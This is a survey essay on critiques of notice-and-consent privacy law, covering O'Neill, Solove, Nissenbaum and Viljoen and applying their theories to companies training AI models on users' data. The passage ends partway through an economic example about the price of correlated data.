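# Critiques of notice and consent, and relational alternatives for AI data

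## Notice and consent, and Manson and O'Neill's account of what consent does (2007)

Notice and consent is the practice of telling people how an organisation will use their data and treating their agreement, or their failure to object, as permission. American lawyers often call it notice and choice. Everyday examples include privacy policies, cookie banners and the boxes people tick when they open an account. The practice leaves the data subject, the person the data is about, to read the notice, weigh it and decide.

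The notice-and-consent model came from medicine. After the Second World War, in response to the experiments of Nazi doctors, the Nuremberg Code made the voluntary consent of the human subject "absolutely essential" to medical research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts how the same requirement displaced the ethos of "doctor knows best" in ordinary treatment over the twentieth century. A patient gives informed consent when she is competent to decide, understands what the doctor has told her about the procedure, and agrees freely. Lawmakers applied the idea to information. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014), Barocas and Nissenbaum describe four decades of privacy protection that relied on anonymisation, which cuts the link between data and an identifiable person, and informed consent, which tries to make collection and processing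 a matter of individual choice.

### Two legal forms of consent

Notice and consent began in the United States as self-regulation. The privacy lawyer Daniel Solove, in *Murky Consent* (2024), traces it to the late 1990s, when companies began to post privacy notices on their websites and visitors could read them and then stay or leave. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed the arrangement in a 1998 report to Congress, which said that a company could easily give notice by posting its practices on its site, and that users could exercise choice by "simply clicking a box on the computer screen". The FTC also found that the vast majority of online businesses had not yet posted a notice, though it asked Congress to legislate only for children's privacy. It contributed mainly through enforcement, by treating a broken promise in a privacy notice as a deceptive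 trade practice. This mattered because courts have never consistently accepted that such a notice is a contract. Congress then wrote the model into law for financial institutions in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which requires them to send customers a notice and let them opt out of some sharing, and treats customers who do nothing as having agreed.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, does not allow that inference. Consent under the GDPR must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the data subject must give it through an action such as ticking a box. Different kinds of processing need separate consents. Some US statutes also require express consent, though, including those on children's data and health records, and the GDPR allows processing on grounds other than consent. One of these is an organisation's legitimate interest,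 provided the person's rights do not outweigh it. Solove prefers the European form of consent to the American one but thinks both fail, partly because hardly anyone reads or understands the notices.

Consent matters so much because it changes what other people may do. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this power "moral magic" and wrote that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), she compared it to promising, which creates an obligation for the person who promises, whereas consent creates a right for someone else. A company that can show consent has therefore acquired a right it lacked before, so it matters a good deal whether ticking a box or staying silent can confer that right.

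### Consent as a waiver

The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill asked that question about medicine in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), where they set out to replace what critics call the disclosure model. On this model, a doctor or researcher passes on all the relevant information, and the patient exercises her autonomy by using it to choose rationally. Manson and O'Neill think the model depends on a misleading picture of information as a substance that sits in one person, as in a container, and flows through a conduit into another. In their chapter *How to rethink informed consent*, they object that this picture highlights the message and hides the act of communicating. People inform one another through acts such as asserting or explaining, and norms of intelligibility, relevance, accuracy and honesty apply to those acts. Their audience already believes some things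 and not others, so a patient may doubt what she hears, misunderstand it, or draw conclusions the doctor never had in mind.

If the quality of consent depends on how much information is conveyed, every failure of understanding looks like a reason for a longer form. Lerner (2008), reviewing the book in *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill*, summarises the dilemma Manson and O'Neill see: doctors and researchers can either practise "systematic hypocrisy", in which everyone falls short of the official standard and nobody admits it, or seriously try to meet the standard and get nothing else done.

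No amount of effort would meet it, because of the logic of consent, which O'Neill had already set out in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001). Consent is a propositional attitude. Like belief, it is a stance towards a situation under some description, and it does not necessarily carry over when the description changes. The standard example is Oedipus, who agreed to marry Jocasta but did not agree to marry his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. More generally, a person who consents to *p* has not necessarily consented to what *p* entails or causes. O'Neill's own examples are medical. A patient may agree to a diagnostic genetic test without having agreed to receive the bad news that a positive result brings, or agree to an operation without accepting even its likely consequences.

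Longer forms cannot close this gap. Any action has indefinitely many true descriptions, and a form can include only some of them, so consent is never fully specific. It is also never fully explicit, because the words on a form depend on unstated assumptions shared by writer and reader. Writing those assumptions down adds new sentences, which depend on further assumptions.

More specific consent is not always better. Detail uses up attention, and O'Neill holds that consent obtained by overwhelming someone's capacity to understand justifies nothing. Institutions that respond by adding safeguards can make matters worse, since people must also understand the safeguards before agreeing. In medical research, a hospital cannot get specific consent at the time of treatment for studies that nobody has designed yet, and if researchers later reach only some of the patients, the sample is skewed.

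Biobanks, which store tissue and health data for research, largely do what this argument recommends. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (2026), a review of their guidelines, identifies broad consent as the internationally endorsed default: donors agree to a defined range of future research under stated governance. The review also describes how fragile such agreement is. In 2024 and 2025, UK Biobank faced controversy after its data reached research connected with insurance and embryo screening, when donors had heard about therapeutic purposes. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs to research* (2026), about 220 lay participants rated the validity of a hypothetical donor's consent on a seven-point scale. Their mean rating was 6.49 when she had received specific information, 5.79 when the information was broad and 4.87 when she had none. Participants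 thus accepted broad consent as valid and specific consent as somewhat more so. This is compatible with the claim that specificity is not *always* better, but it is evidence against dismissing specificity as paperwork.

On Manson and O'Neill's account, consent is a waiver, an act by which a person sets aside, for a particular purpose, an obligation that others owe them. People have a general obligation not to cut one another open. A patient who consents to surgery sets that obligation aside for this surgeon and this operation, but it remains in force for everyone else. Because an obligation must exist before anyone can waive it, consent cannot be the foundation of medical ethics or of the ethics of data. Some other argument has to establish what people owe each other.

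The standards for good consent follow from this. They vary with the stakes, since open-heart surgery requires waiving much more than taking a pulse does, so Manson and O'Neill want a flexible policy that "focuses on the obligations and expectations to be waived" (quoted in Lerner). The person asking must speak intelligibly and honestly about what matters to the decision, and the person answering must be free to refuse. O'Neill adds that people need simple ways to check that what they agreed to is what was done, and to hold those in charge to account. She doubted that individual consent could be enough for large genetic databases and suggested a two-stage process as one option. The public would first consent to a system for holding and using data, and individuals would then consent to particular uses within it. The deCODE genetics project in Iceland used a process of this kind, and critics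 objected to how its organisers ran the public stage.

### The criticism of data protection law

Manson and O'Neill's waiver account also conflicts with the design of data protection law. Their chapter *Informational privacy and data protection* compares surgery, which is invasive, with prying into someone's affairs, which is intrusive. Both are actions, and consent lifts a prohibition on doing them. Data protection law instead starts from kinds of information.

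O'Neill (2011), in *Is Current Data Protection Legislation Coherent?*, applied this argument to the UK's Data Protection Act 1998, which followed a European directive of 1995. The Act divided information into personal and non-personal, and regulated almost anything anyone might do with personal information as "processing". O'Neill thinks nobody can sort information this way. A doctor's receptionist who calls out a patient's home address in the waiting room discloses personal information that the surgery ought to keep to itself, but the same address is in the electoral register, where anyone may look it up. Whether a detail identifies a person also depends on what else the reader knows. O'Neill would prefer to extend the law of confidentiality, which governs acts of communication whatever their content. Under that law, someone who receives information in confidence may not pass it on without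 also passing on the obligation.

She overstates her case when she says the Act allowed the use of personal information only with consent, apart from exceptional permissions, and asks whether a doctor who rereads old patients' notes before treating a new one has broken the law. The Act had other lawful grounds, including an organisation's legitimate interests and, for health records, medical purposes. Her main criticism still holds. The GDPR kept the directive's basic definition of personal data, and under both laws the nature of the information determines whether any rule applies, before anyone considers how it is used.

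### A worked case: text that trains a model

Lerner complained that the book contains almost no case studies, and Manson and O'Neill did not write about machine learning, so the following example extends their theory. Suppose a user of an online document service ticks a box beside the words "we may use your content to improve our services". Three years later, the company uses the stored documents as training data for a language model, which it licenses to other firms.

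Someone who stores her letters with a company can expect its staff not to read them, pass them on or put them to unrelated uses. The company owed the user this before she ticked anything, and her tick waived part of it. On an ordinary reading, it let the company examine her documents to find faults or improve the search function. "Improving our services" and "training a model that other firms will pay for, and that may reproduce passages from the documents" could both accurately describe what the company later did, but consent to the first description does not carry over to the second.

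Manson and O'Neill deny that consent can ever be fully specific, so the vagueness of the sentence does not by itself invalidate the waiver. On their account, what matters is how the company communicated. If its managers were already planning the model and chose bland words so that nobody would object, they were dishonest, and the user's tick waived nothing that the wording concealed. If nobody had yet thought of the model, the company was honest, but the user released it only from obligations that stood in the way of maintenance and repair. The company is still obliged not to put her letters to unrelated uses, so it must ask again or find a justification other than consent. A user who merely failed to untick a box waived even less, since inaction, as O'Neill points out, may show only that a person did not notice, did not understand, or expected to be worse off for objecting.

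When the user ticked the box, she waived only her own claims. Suppose her documents include a friend's account of an illness, told in confidence. She owes the friend confidentiality, and the company plausibly owes the friend something too once it holds the account. Her consent releases neither of them from these obligations. O'Neill found the same problem in genetics. If a young person tests positive for Huntington's disease, the result shows that a parent who has no symptoms yet will develop it, even though the parent agreed to no test and may have chosen not to know. Requiring consent from everyone concerned is not an easy remedy, because relatives could then stop a person from learning about her own health. The user's consent also does not change what the company owes to people who are not mentioned in the documents but on whom someone later uses the model.

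Manson later raised a further difficulty, reported in *Open consent, biobanking and data protection law* (2015). He holds that data protection law assumes "communicative" information, which is already in words, so that an organisation can tell a data subject what knowledge it holds about her. Raw genetic material does not fit that assumption. A user's letters do, but a model learns from patterns across millions of documents. The company could accurately describe each of her letters without telling her anything about those patterns.

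The theory does not list the obligations at stake. It is an open question whether an AI company owes a writer anything she could waive when she has published her text openly. The company needs her consent only if it owes her something, and in that case a notice she never saw has not removed the obligation.

### Bullock's objection

The philosopher Emma Bullock argued in 2010 that the waiver model fails for much the same reasons that Manson and O'Neill give for rejecting the disclosure model. They object that disclosure sets a standard people can rarely meet, but Bullock replies that their own account of communication is too intricate for consent procedures to satisfy easily. She also thinks they tacitly rely on respect for autonomy to justify consent, although they call that justification empty.

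The charge of intricacy succeeds only in part. A surgeon cannot convey every relevant truth about an operation, but she can speak plainly and honestly and answer questions, which is no more than ordinarily difficult. Bromwich and Millum (2013) also separate what the asker must disclose from what the other person must understand, so that consent can be valid even if the patient does not understand some of what the surgeon ought to disclose. Still, the idea of a waiver does not by itself settle how much understanding consent requires. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes consent in very similar terms, as something that "releases people from duties". Yet according to *Contentment is not consent* (2026), he also holds that a person must have understood the risks, benefits and alternatives before her consent is valid. Accepting both claims restores the heavy burden of information. Bullock's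 point is strongest online, where a company with a hundred million users cannot adapt its explanation to each of them or see who looks puzzled. A tick-box will seldom meet norms that a surgeon could satisfy in a ten-minute conversation, but this seems a better reason to distrust the tick-box than to doubt the norms.

Her objection about autonomy is the stronger of the two. Manson and O'Neill defend consent requirements as protection against assault, deceit, coercion and exploitation. That explains why a surgeon may not deceive a patient and then operate on her, but not why the patient, rather than her family or a panel of doctors, has the power to lift the prohibition on cutting her. The natural answer is that she has the right to decide about her own body, which is a principle of autonomy, though a minimal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related difficulty. If a doctor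 explains a risk honestly and well but the patient misunderstands it, the doctor ought to try again, even though there is no longer any abuse to prevent. Wilson (2007), in *Is respect for autonomy defensible?*, likewise agreed with O'Neill that autonomous choices do not command respect just because they are autonomous, but found her alternative inadequate.

Manson and O'Neill, however, reject a thicker principle, on which consent matters because it expresses an informed and rational choice. They have good grounds to reject it, since doctors may not force surgery on a competent patient who refuses it because of a simple factual mistake, even though that refusal is not autonomous in the thick sense. A defender of the waiver model can keep the thin principle and drop the thick one, in which case Bullock has shown only that the model is incomplete. The missing part is harder to supply for data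 than for surgery. A patient's body clearly belongs to the patient, but a message that one person wrote to another about a third has no obvious owner. Until someone works out what a company owes each of the three people, it is unclear which of them could release the company from its obligations.

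## Solove and Nissenbaum on why individual choice fails (2010 to 2024)

Even if the law defined what companies owe the people whose data they hold, someone would still have to decide which of those obligations to waive for each company. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), Solove used the term "privacy self-management" for a system that leaves these decisions to each person, who has rights to notice, access and consent and weighs the costs and benefits of every use of her data. He traced it to the Fair Information Practices, a set of principles in a 1973 US government report. Most versions of those principles require organisations to inform people and ask for their consent, but do not specify which data organisations may collect or how they may use it.

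Solove wants to keep privacy self-management, but thinks it is "being asked to do work beyond its capabilities". He first describes how real people choose badly, then argues that a fully informed and rational person would fail too.

### How people choose

Solove cites a 2006 survey in which only 20% of people said they read privacy notices most of the time, and an earlier one in which 4.5% said they always did. These self-reported figures are probably too high, since another study found that people opened online standard-form contracts less than 1% of the time.

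People who skip the notice also tend to overestimate how much it protects them, so a privacy policy can reassure them just by existing, whatever it permits. In a 2005 survey of American shoppers, 75% believed that a website with a privacy policy could not share their information with other companies. In 2014, as Solove reports in *Murky Consent*, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of respondents thought a privacy policy guaranteed confidentiality.

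People who read and understand a notice may still lack the expertise to judge the risk, and their judgement shifts with how a company presents the choice. Familiar dangers seem larger than unfamiliar ones. People also disclose more when they feel in control, whether or not the control is real, so a page of privacy settings could lead them to share more.

Solove attributes the gap between people saying they value privacy and handing over data for trivial rewards to the distortions just described. Some economists and commentators instead conclude that people do not value privacy much, which would mean that notice and consent works well enough. The survey evidence favours Solove, because someone who clicks past a privacy policy believing that it forbids sharing has not shown that she doesn't mind her data being shared.

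### The hours needed to read the notices

Better education or design might reduce these cognitive problems, but Solove's structural problems would remain. The simplest is scale. He compares the data subject to a student whose five or six teachers each assign a reasonable amount of reading for the same evening. Even if every company wrote a clear notice, a person would have too many to manage, and she would also have to find the companies that hold her data without her knowledge.

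McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), worked out the total for American internet users at the time. Their calculation has three steps:

- The median policy among 75 popular websites had 2,514 words. At 250 words a minute, it takes about 10 minutes to read.
- Audience figures for March 2008 suggested 171 different sites a month, at home and at work. Multiplying by twelve and removing an estimated share of repeat visits leaves 1,462 sites a year.
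- 1,462 policies at 10 minutes each come to about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day.

The article's inputs yield 244 hours, with a range of 181 to 304 depending on the length of the policies and the number of sites. Its conclusion gives 201 hours instead, and later writers, including Solove, have repeated that number. The weak point is the site count, because 171 a month fits someone who browses both at home and at work. The average across all users was 105, which would lower the estimate to roughly 150 hours. The well-known cost estimate of $781 billion a year is even less reliable, because most of it comes from valuing an hour at work at twice the average wage.

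Newer measurements mostly show reading time rising. Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, kept the assumption of 1,462 sites and found that the average policy took 17 minutes to read in 2021. That adds up to more than 400 hours a year, over double her own figure of 190 hours for 2008. However, the results depend heavily on which websites a researcher samples. According to *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020), which covers a million documents, the median policy grew from 876 words in 2009 to 1,522 in 2019. At the same reading speed and with the same number of sites, policies of the 2019 length would take only about 148 hours a year to read.

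Other choices raise the estimate. *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection* (2018) includes the policies of outside companies that collect data through a website, which brings the reading time for a single site to 84.7 minutes. In Australia, Gupta and Campbell (2024), in *The cost of managing your privacy*, had participants log the policies of every site and app they used in 24 hours, and estimated that reading them would take 14 hours. The study had only nine participants, who logged a site again when they opened it on another device, so the figure is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement. Still, nobody spends even 148 hours a year reading privacy policies.

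Gupta and Campbell also found that their Australian participants needed about two minutes to adjust the settings on a site. Their one European participant needed 3.1 seconds, probably because European sites offered a button that rejects all cookies. Law can evidently make refusal quick, and Solove has to account for that. He accepts that a blanket refusal is easy, but his objection concerns people who want to accept some uses and refuse others. A language model could now read all 1,462 policies for a person and do much of the work of choosing between uses too. But it could report only what the policies contain, and much of the risk comes from things outside them.

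### Aggregation and later harm

Solove calls the next problem aggregation. A person reveals one harmless fact today and another next year, and an analyst combines them to infer a third that the person would have kept private. Solove imagines someone who has released 50,000 pieces of data over a decade without suffering for it. She then releases one more innocuous piece, and a new algorithm combines it with the rest to infer a fact that harms her. She could not have weighed that risk when she released any of the data, because the algorithm did not exist. The inferred fact might instead have helped her, by revealing a disease early, and she could not have weighed that benefit either.

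Even when people can foresee a harm, it is hard to weigh against the benefit of agreeing. The benefit is usually immediate, such as a discount or access to an app, while the harm is uncertain and may come years later. Many privacy harms are also small. Solove compares them to bee stings, since one hardly matters but a thousand can kill, and under self-management people must decide about each sting separately. They are also not asked to consider how their choices affect anyone else, although a society's intellectual and political life depends partly on how much privacy its members keep. Solove writes in 2024 that, after more than 25 years of studying privacy, he cannot confidently decide whether to buy a smart doorbell.

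AI training makes individual choice harder. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) analysed the privacy policies of six US developers of frontier AI models. All six appear to train on users' chats by default, and some keep the chats indefinitely. A user who leaves the default in place is deciding whether their chats can be used to train models that don't exist yet.

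### The consent dilemma

Solove is reluctant to let the law decide for people instead. He imagines a woman with bulimia who wants to write publicly about her illness. She may lose jobs as a result, but she finds the writing cathartic, hopes to help other sufferers and might make a career of it. A law that stopped her would restrict her freedom in the name of protecting it. Other people like targeted advertising, and some research that uses data without consent benefits everyone. Solove calls the problem the consent dilemma, because consent is often not meaningful, yet overriding people's choices denies them freedom.

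Solove's example makes the dilemma look sharper than it often is. The woman wants to speak, and a ban would silence her. A rule against training AI models on conversations about eating disorders would leave her free to publish whatever she liked and restrict only what a company did afterwards. Some users might want their conversations to improve a model, so the rule would still override their wishes, but they would lose much less than she would under a ban.

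Clearer consent does not resolve the dilemma. Solove was once optimistic about opt-in rules, which let a company act only if the person actively agrees. He changed his mind because companies can make agreement a condition of service. For example, the terms of Apple's iTunes Store ran to more than fifty screens on an iPhone, and users had to accept them to get apps. Explicit consent may also embolden a company to do more with the data than it would if the person had simply not objected.

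In 2013 Solove offered four directions for reform, summarised on his website. Lawmakers should develop a coherent approach to consent that reflects how people actually decide, which might include nudges, ways of presenting options that steer people without forbidding anything. They should accept that people can manage their privacy only selectively. They should pay more attention to later uses of data than to its collection, perhaps with an agency that reviews new uses as companies propose them. They should also write substantive rules about what companies may do, most of which people could waive, with outright bans for extreme cases.

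### Murky consent

By 2024 Solove had concluded that most privacy consent is a fiction and that attempts to make it real tend to give the fiction more authority. He proposes that the law treat such consent as "murky consent", a weak, revocable licence valid only if the company respects four duties. He discusses AI training only briefly, but each duty has fairly clear consequences for a developer that trains on its users' conversations.

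The *duty to obtain consent appropriately* requires a stricter consent procedure when the risk is higher, and it forbids manipulation. An opt-out might be enough for the ratings that users give to a chatbot's answers. For conversations about illness or debt, the developer would have to ask users to opt in, perhaps after a warning that slows them down.

Under the *duty to avoid thwarting reasonable expectations*, consent does not cover surprising uses. Solove mentions AI here, noting that a company can at present train algorithms on people's data just by adding a statement to its privacy notice. If people would not reasonably expect the training, that statement would have no effect, whether they ticked a box or merely failed to object. The company would then need actual consent, which Solove thinks is very hard to obtain, or a legal ground other than consent.

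The *duty of loyalty* requires a company to put the individual's interests before its own. Under a strict reading, it would stop a developer from training on someone's conversations merely to improve its product, although the developer would reply that that person will use the improved product too. Solove gives the example of a clause that makes customers give up their right to sue, which the duty would normally invalidate.

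Finally, the *duty to avoid unreasonable risk* covers harm to society as well as to the individual. A developer would have to delete conversations it no longer needs and test whether its model repeats private details from conversations. It would also need a good reason to train on children's chats, as four of the six companies King and colleagues examined appear to do.

These duties largely determine whether a use is allowed. If a use is expected, loyal and reasonably safe, a person's consent adds little beyond the chance to refuse, and if it is not, her consent makes no difference. In Manson and O'Neill's terms, Solove has listed obligations that a click cannot waive. He denies that this is the "nanny state through the backdoor", because people may still take risks that are merely bad for them. Yet he also writes that murky consent should be invalid "if it is a bad deal for people". The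 two claims contradict each other, and a regulator who followed the second would return to the paternalist side of the dilemma.

Solove wants companies to remain unsure whether their licence is valid, so that they act cautiously. This approach suits uses of data that a company can stop. If, after training, a court finds a developer's licence invalid or a user withdraws consent, the developer can delete the conversation, but removing its influence from the model may require retraining it.

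### The transparency paradox and the defence of notice

In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a different problem, which she called the transparency paradox. People won't read a notice that includes all the details that matter, and a notice short enough for them to read has to omit some of those details. "We use your conversations to improve our models" is quick to read but leaves out who sees the conversations, how long the company keeps them and whether the model might repeat them. In a passage that Solove quotes, Barocas and Nissenbaum add that full detail would "overwhelm even savvy users because the practices themselves are volatile and indeterminate".

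Simpler wording in privacy notices has not helped much. Solove describes an experiment in which Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton showed people notices of varying simplicity. The differences had essentially no effect on what people understood, what they were willing to disclose or what rights they thought they had.

The legal scholar Ryan Calo replied to this kind of pessimism in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)* (2012). Critics had mostly tested written notices, and he proposed "visceral" notice, which people experience directly, like the graphic images that US regulators wanted to put on cigarette packets. Solove answers that death from cancer is concrete and terrible, whereas the consequences of disclosing data are abstract and hard to convey in a picture. Solove's objection is weaker for chatbots than for websites, because a chatbot can respond to what a user is typing.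 When she begins to describe a lump, it could warn her that employees may read the conversation. That warning would be vivid and well timed, but it wouldn't tell her what an analyst could infer by combining the lump with 50,000 other facts.

Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, agrees that notice cannot support consent, but he proposes to separate the two and defends notice on other grounds. Critics object that notice and consent gives people too little agency over their data. Susser sees this as a reason to keep even "flawed and partial mechanisms" for strengthening that agency. Privacy disclosures are among the few transparency tools that already exist.

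This makes the paradox much less of a problem. If reading a notice no longer counts as giving permission, ordinary users don't need to read it, and it can be as long as a regulator or journalist requires. King and colleagues learned from privacy policies that companies train on chats by default, though they found that the policies often lacked essential information. Writing a notice can also make a company examine its own data practices. Solove noted in 2013 that many American banks only investigated where their customers' data went when the law made them describe it.

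### Contextual integrity

Notice can disclose a practice without showing whether it is acceptable. Nissenbaum judges acceptability by contextual integrity, a theory she set out at length in *Privacy in Context* (2010). Under this theory, social settings such as health care, education and friendship each have norms about how information should move, and a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of its setting. A full description of a flow specifies five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information moves, such as confidentiality, sale or legal compulsion).

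Suppose a woman tells her doctor about chest pains, and later types the same description into a chatbot whose developer trains on conversations.

| Parameter | Telling the doctor | Telling the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The woman | The woman, then the company when it passes her chat into training |
| Recipient | The doctor and colleagues who treat her | The company, any staff who review chats, and perhaps later users if the model repeats details |
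| Type of information | Symptoms | Symptoms |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for her treatment | On the company's terms, with training allowed unless she opts out |

The subject and the type of information stay the same, so a law that sorts information by type, as O'Neill criticised, would treat both flows alike. But the recipients and the transmission principle differ, which on Nissenbaum's theory is enough to raise a presumption against the new flow. Consent is only one of many transmission principles in this theory. The doctor may consult a cardiologist without asking again, because the norms of medicine allow it, but could not sell the notes to an advertiser on the basis of a line in the registration form.

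A developer could object that the woman was using a general-purpose product, not visiting a clinic, and that people expect companies to keep what they type into websites. Nissenbaum denies that being online is a separate setting. Banking through a website is still banking, and someone who looks up her symptoms online is doing what she might once have done in a library or a doctor's surgery. This partly answers the objection, but how the company should treat her data still depends on which comparison is used, because a librarian owes her less care than a doctor does and keeps her enquiries confidential for different reasons.

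Critics also find the theory conservative, because it presumes in favour of existing norms, and existing norms can be bad. For example, doctors used to tell a patient's family about a fatal diagnosis and keep it from the patient. Nissenbaum replies that the presumption can be overturned. She judges a practice that departs from the norm by whose interests it serves or harms, how it affects values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old norm did. Telling patients the truth about their diagnosis is justified by these criteria, even though it broke with the old norm.

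Training a model on the symptoms people describe could serve the purpose of health care if the model learns to recognise heart attacks sooner, or damage it if people who learn of the training stop describing embarrassing symptoms. The case for allowing it is stronger if the developer removes identifying details and keeps the data away from advertisers. Deciding whether to allow it requires knowing how many users hold back and how much the model improves, and a consent form includes neither.

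For web scraping, the automated copying of pages across the internet, there may be no norm to start from. Someone who answered a stranger's question on a public forum in 2012 had no expectations about language models. Nissenbaum rejects the view that public information is free for any use, since people follow norms even about what they see in the street. She would begin with the forum's purpose. If the forum exists to spread useful answers, a model that learns from them arguably serves that purpose. If it exists so that people can help one another, a model that draws its visitors away may destroy it. The forum's members could reasonably hold either view. The theory gives them a better question to argue about than whether they ticked a consent box, but no procedure for settling it.

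## Data about some people used on others: Viljoen's relational theory (2021)

Even someone who reads every privacy notice and chooses wisely each time controls only the data she gives away herself. Companies can still learn about her from data about other people. In their 2014 article in Communications of the ACM, Barocas and Nissenbaum called this the "tyranny of the minority", in which the few people who agree to disclose something expose everyone who resembles them. For example, the American retailer Target wanted to identify its pregnant customers. Its analysts worked out what was distinctive about the purchases of the small number who used its baby shower registry, then searched other customers' records for the same pattern.

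Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that refusing consent protects a person less the more closely the people who consent resemble the whole population. Removing names from the records doesn't help much, because the analyst needs the rule that connects purchases to pregnancy, not the names. They would keep consent, but not as the only safeguard. In medical research, a patient sees a consent form only after a review board has judged the study acceptable. Barocas and Nissenbaum want society to decide in a similar way which choices about data a company may offer people.

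### Adam, Ben and the tattoo

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Viljoen built a theory of data law around these effects on other people. Her main example is based on a real project. In 2018, privacy activists reported that the FBI had given nineteen companies and academic groups access to images of prisoners' tattoos to develop software that could identify people and recognise gang symbols. Viljoen imagines a company called TattooView AI that sells such software to the police. The FBI's database includes a photograph of a tattoo on a prisoner, Adam, and the police later use the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam had no real choice about the photograph. If the law had let him refuse, he probably would have, and his photograph could not have led the police to Ben.

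Viljoen then changes only how TattooView gets its images. The company now buys a social platform where enthusiasts share pictures of their tattoos. Adam, a former gang member who regrets his past, has posted his own pictures there and tagged them as gang-related, hoping to help identify other members. Nobody coerced him, and the company uses his pictures as he wished, but the police still detain Ben.

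In Manson and O'Neill's terms, Adam has waived TattooView's obligations to him, but he could not waive any obligations it has to Ben. In *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, a short statement of her theory, Viljoen writes, "As a rule, I cannot consent on behalf of another", but she thinks that in practice people do so all the time.

Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and TattooView a vertical data relation. It connects a data subject with the organisation that collects the data, and is governed by contracts, privacy law and consumer law. The relation between Adam and Ben is a horizontal data relation, which connects people whose data a company collects with people who share a feature with them and are acted on because of it. These relations hold between populations, which Viljoen labels Pcollect (everyone who supplies pictures of the tattoo) and Puse (everyone on whom the police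 use the software). Ben's interest in how the company uses the pictures is the same whether they came from Adam, a stranger or Ben himself. So even in the first version of the story, Adam's right to refuse protects Ben only if the other people with that tattoo refuse too.

The effects can also be very unequal. US immigration authorities used location data to identify and arrest people they suspected of being undocumented immigrants. They bought the data from a company called Venntel, which got it from ordinary phone apps such as games and weather services. Millions of people had given up their location on similar terms, but most ran almost no risk of arrest. In another of Viljoen's examples, Alice installs an Amazon Ring, a doorbell with a camera, and joins an app that shares alerts with the local police. The camera can film her neighbours Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black, and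 may make both safer. But Cara is more likely to suffer violence when a neighbour or a police officer acts on an alert, and a law based only on Alice's consent does not account for that difference in risk.

### Why the effect on Ben is not a side effect

An economist would call Ben's detention an externality, meaning a harm to someone outside the transaction. Viljoen accepts the description but thinks it explains little. A factory owner would probably eliminate pollution if doing so were free, since pollution earns the factory nothing. TattooView would not want to eliminate its effect on people like Ben, because its customers pay to find them.

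Viljoen argues that much of the data economy works by using data about some people on others. One person's data is nearly worthless by itself, but a large collection lets a company predict what other people will do, and predictions generally improve as the collection grows. Companies therefore have a strong reason to gather as much as they can from everyone. Machine learning also lets a developer train a model on one group's data and use it on people who have never dealt with the developer.

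Viljoen's argument fits some uses of data better than others. A navigation app needs a driver's location to direct that driver, and Viljoen concedes that companies still value data partly for what it tells them about the person it came from. Parsons and Viljoen (2024) later distinguish the prediction value of data from its exchange value in *Valuing Social Data*. But when a company sells predictions about other people, her argument affects what a regulator can do. A regulator can order a factory to fit a pollution filter and let it keep operating, but TattooView could not remove its software's effect on people like Ben and still have anything to sell, so someone has to decide whether the company should sell the software at all.

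### How little one refusal protects

An invented example gives a sense of how much a single refusal achieves, which neither Viljoen nor Barocas and Nissenbaum calculate. Suppose a company wants to know how many of a town's 100,000 households run the dishwasher at night, and gets answers from 1,000 chosen at random. The usual 95% margin of error is at most 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,000), or about 3 percentage points. If one of the thousand refuses and the company does not replace it, the margin widens by less than two thousandths of a percentage point, and a refusal by any of the other 99,000 households has no effect on the result.

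The company would guess what a particular household does by looking at similar ones. If 200 of the thousand households have young children, its estimate for that group is accurate to within about 7 percentage points. For a group with only ten members in the sample, the estimate is nearly useless. This is one reason companies want far more data than a survey needs. It also means the members of a small group could prevent a company from learning about them by all refusing to share their data, though none of them could do it alone.

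The calculation assumes that households that refuse are like those that agree. Suppose instead that 30% of households refuse, and that only 20% of the refusing households run the dishwasher at night, compared with 60% of those that agree. The true figure for the town is 48%, but the company will estimate 60%, and more answers from willing households will not correct the mistake. The households that refused have kept their habits hidden, but they may not be better off, because the company will still apply the 60% figure to them.

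### Payment for data

Many reformers respond to the power of data companies by proposing to give people property rights in their data, or wages for producing it. Viljoen calls these proposals "propertarian". The former US presidential candidate Andrew Yang, for instance, campaigned for a property right in data and later set up a project to make technology companies pay users a "data dividend". Supporters expect such rights to give people more control, produce an efficient market price and spread the industry's wealth.

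Viljoen doubts all of this. Her concern is that a person whose data is worth almost nothing on its own has little to bargain with. She puts less weight on the difficulty of making billions of tiny payments, since online advertising auctions already do something similar. Payment would also encourage people to disclose more and put the most pressure on those who could least afford to turn the money down. Her main objection is that paying Adam for his data does nothing for Ben, even though the data is used on him.

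In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) give a mathematical reason to expect low prices for data. In their model, a platform buys data from users whose characteristics are correlated, so learning about one user improves its guesses about another. They measure this "leaked information" by how much it reduces the error in the platform's estimate.

An example with two users shows the effect. Suppose the platform values complete information about each user at 1, while the first user values her privacy at ½ and the second values hers at *v*. If the first user were alone, the platform could buy her data for ½. But her data also reveals a share ρ² of the information about the second user, where ρ is the correlation between them. The second user has only 1 − ρ² left to protect, so she will sell for *v*(1 − ρ²). Once she sells, the first user is in the same position and will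 accept ½(1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.9, the first user's price falls from 0.5 to 0.095. As the correlation approaches 1, both prices approach zero.

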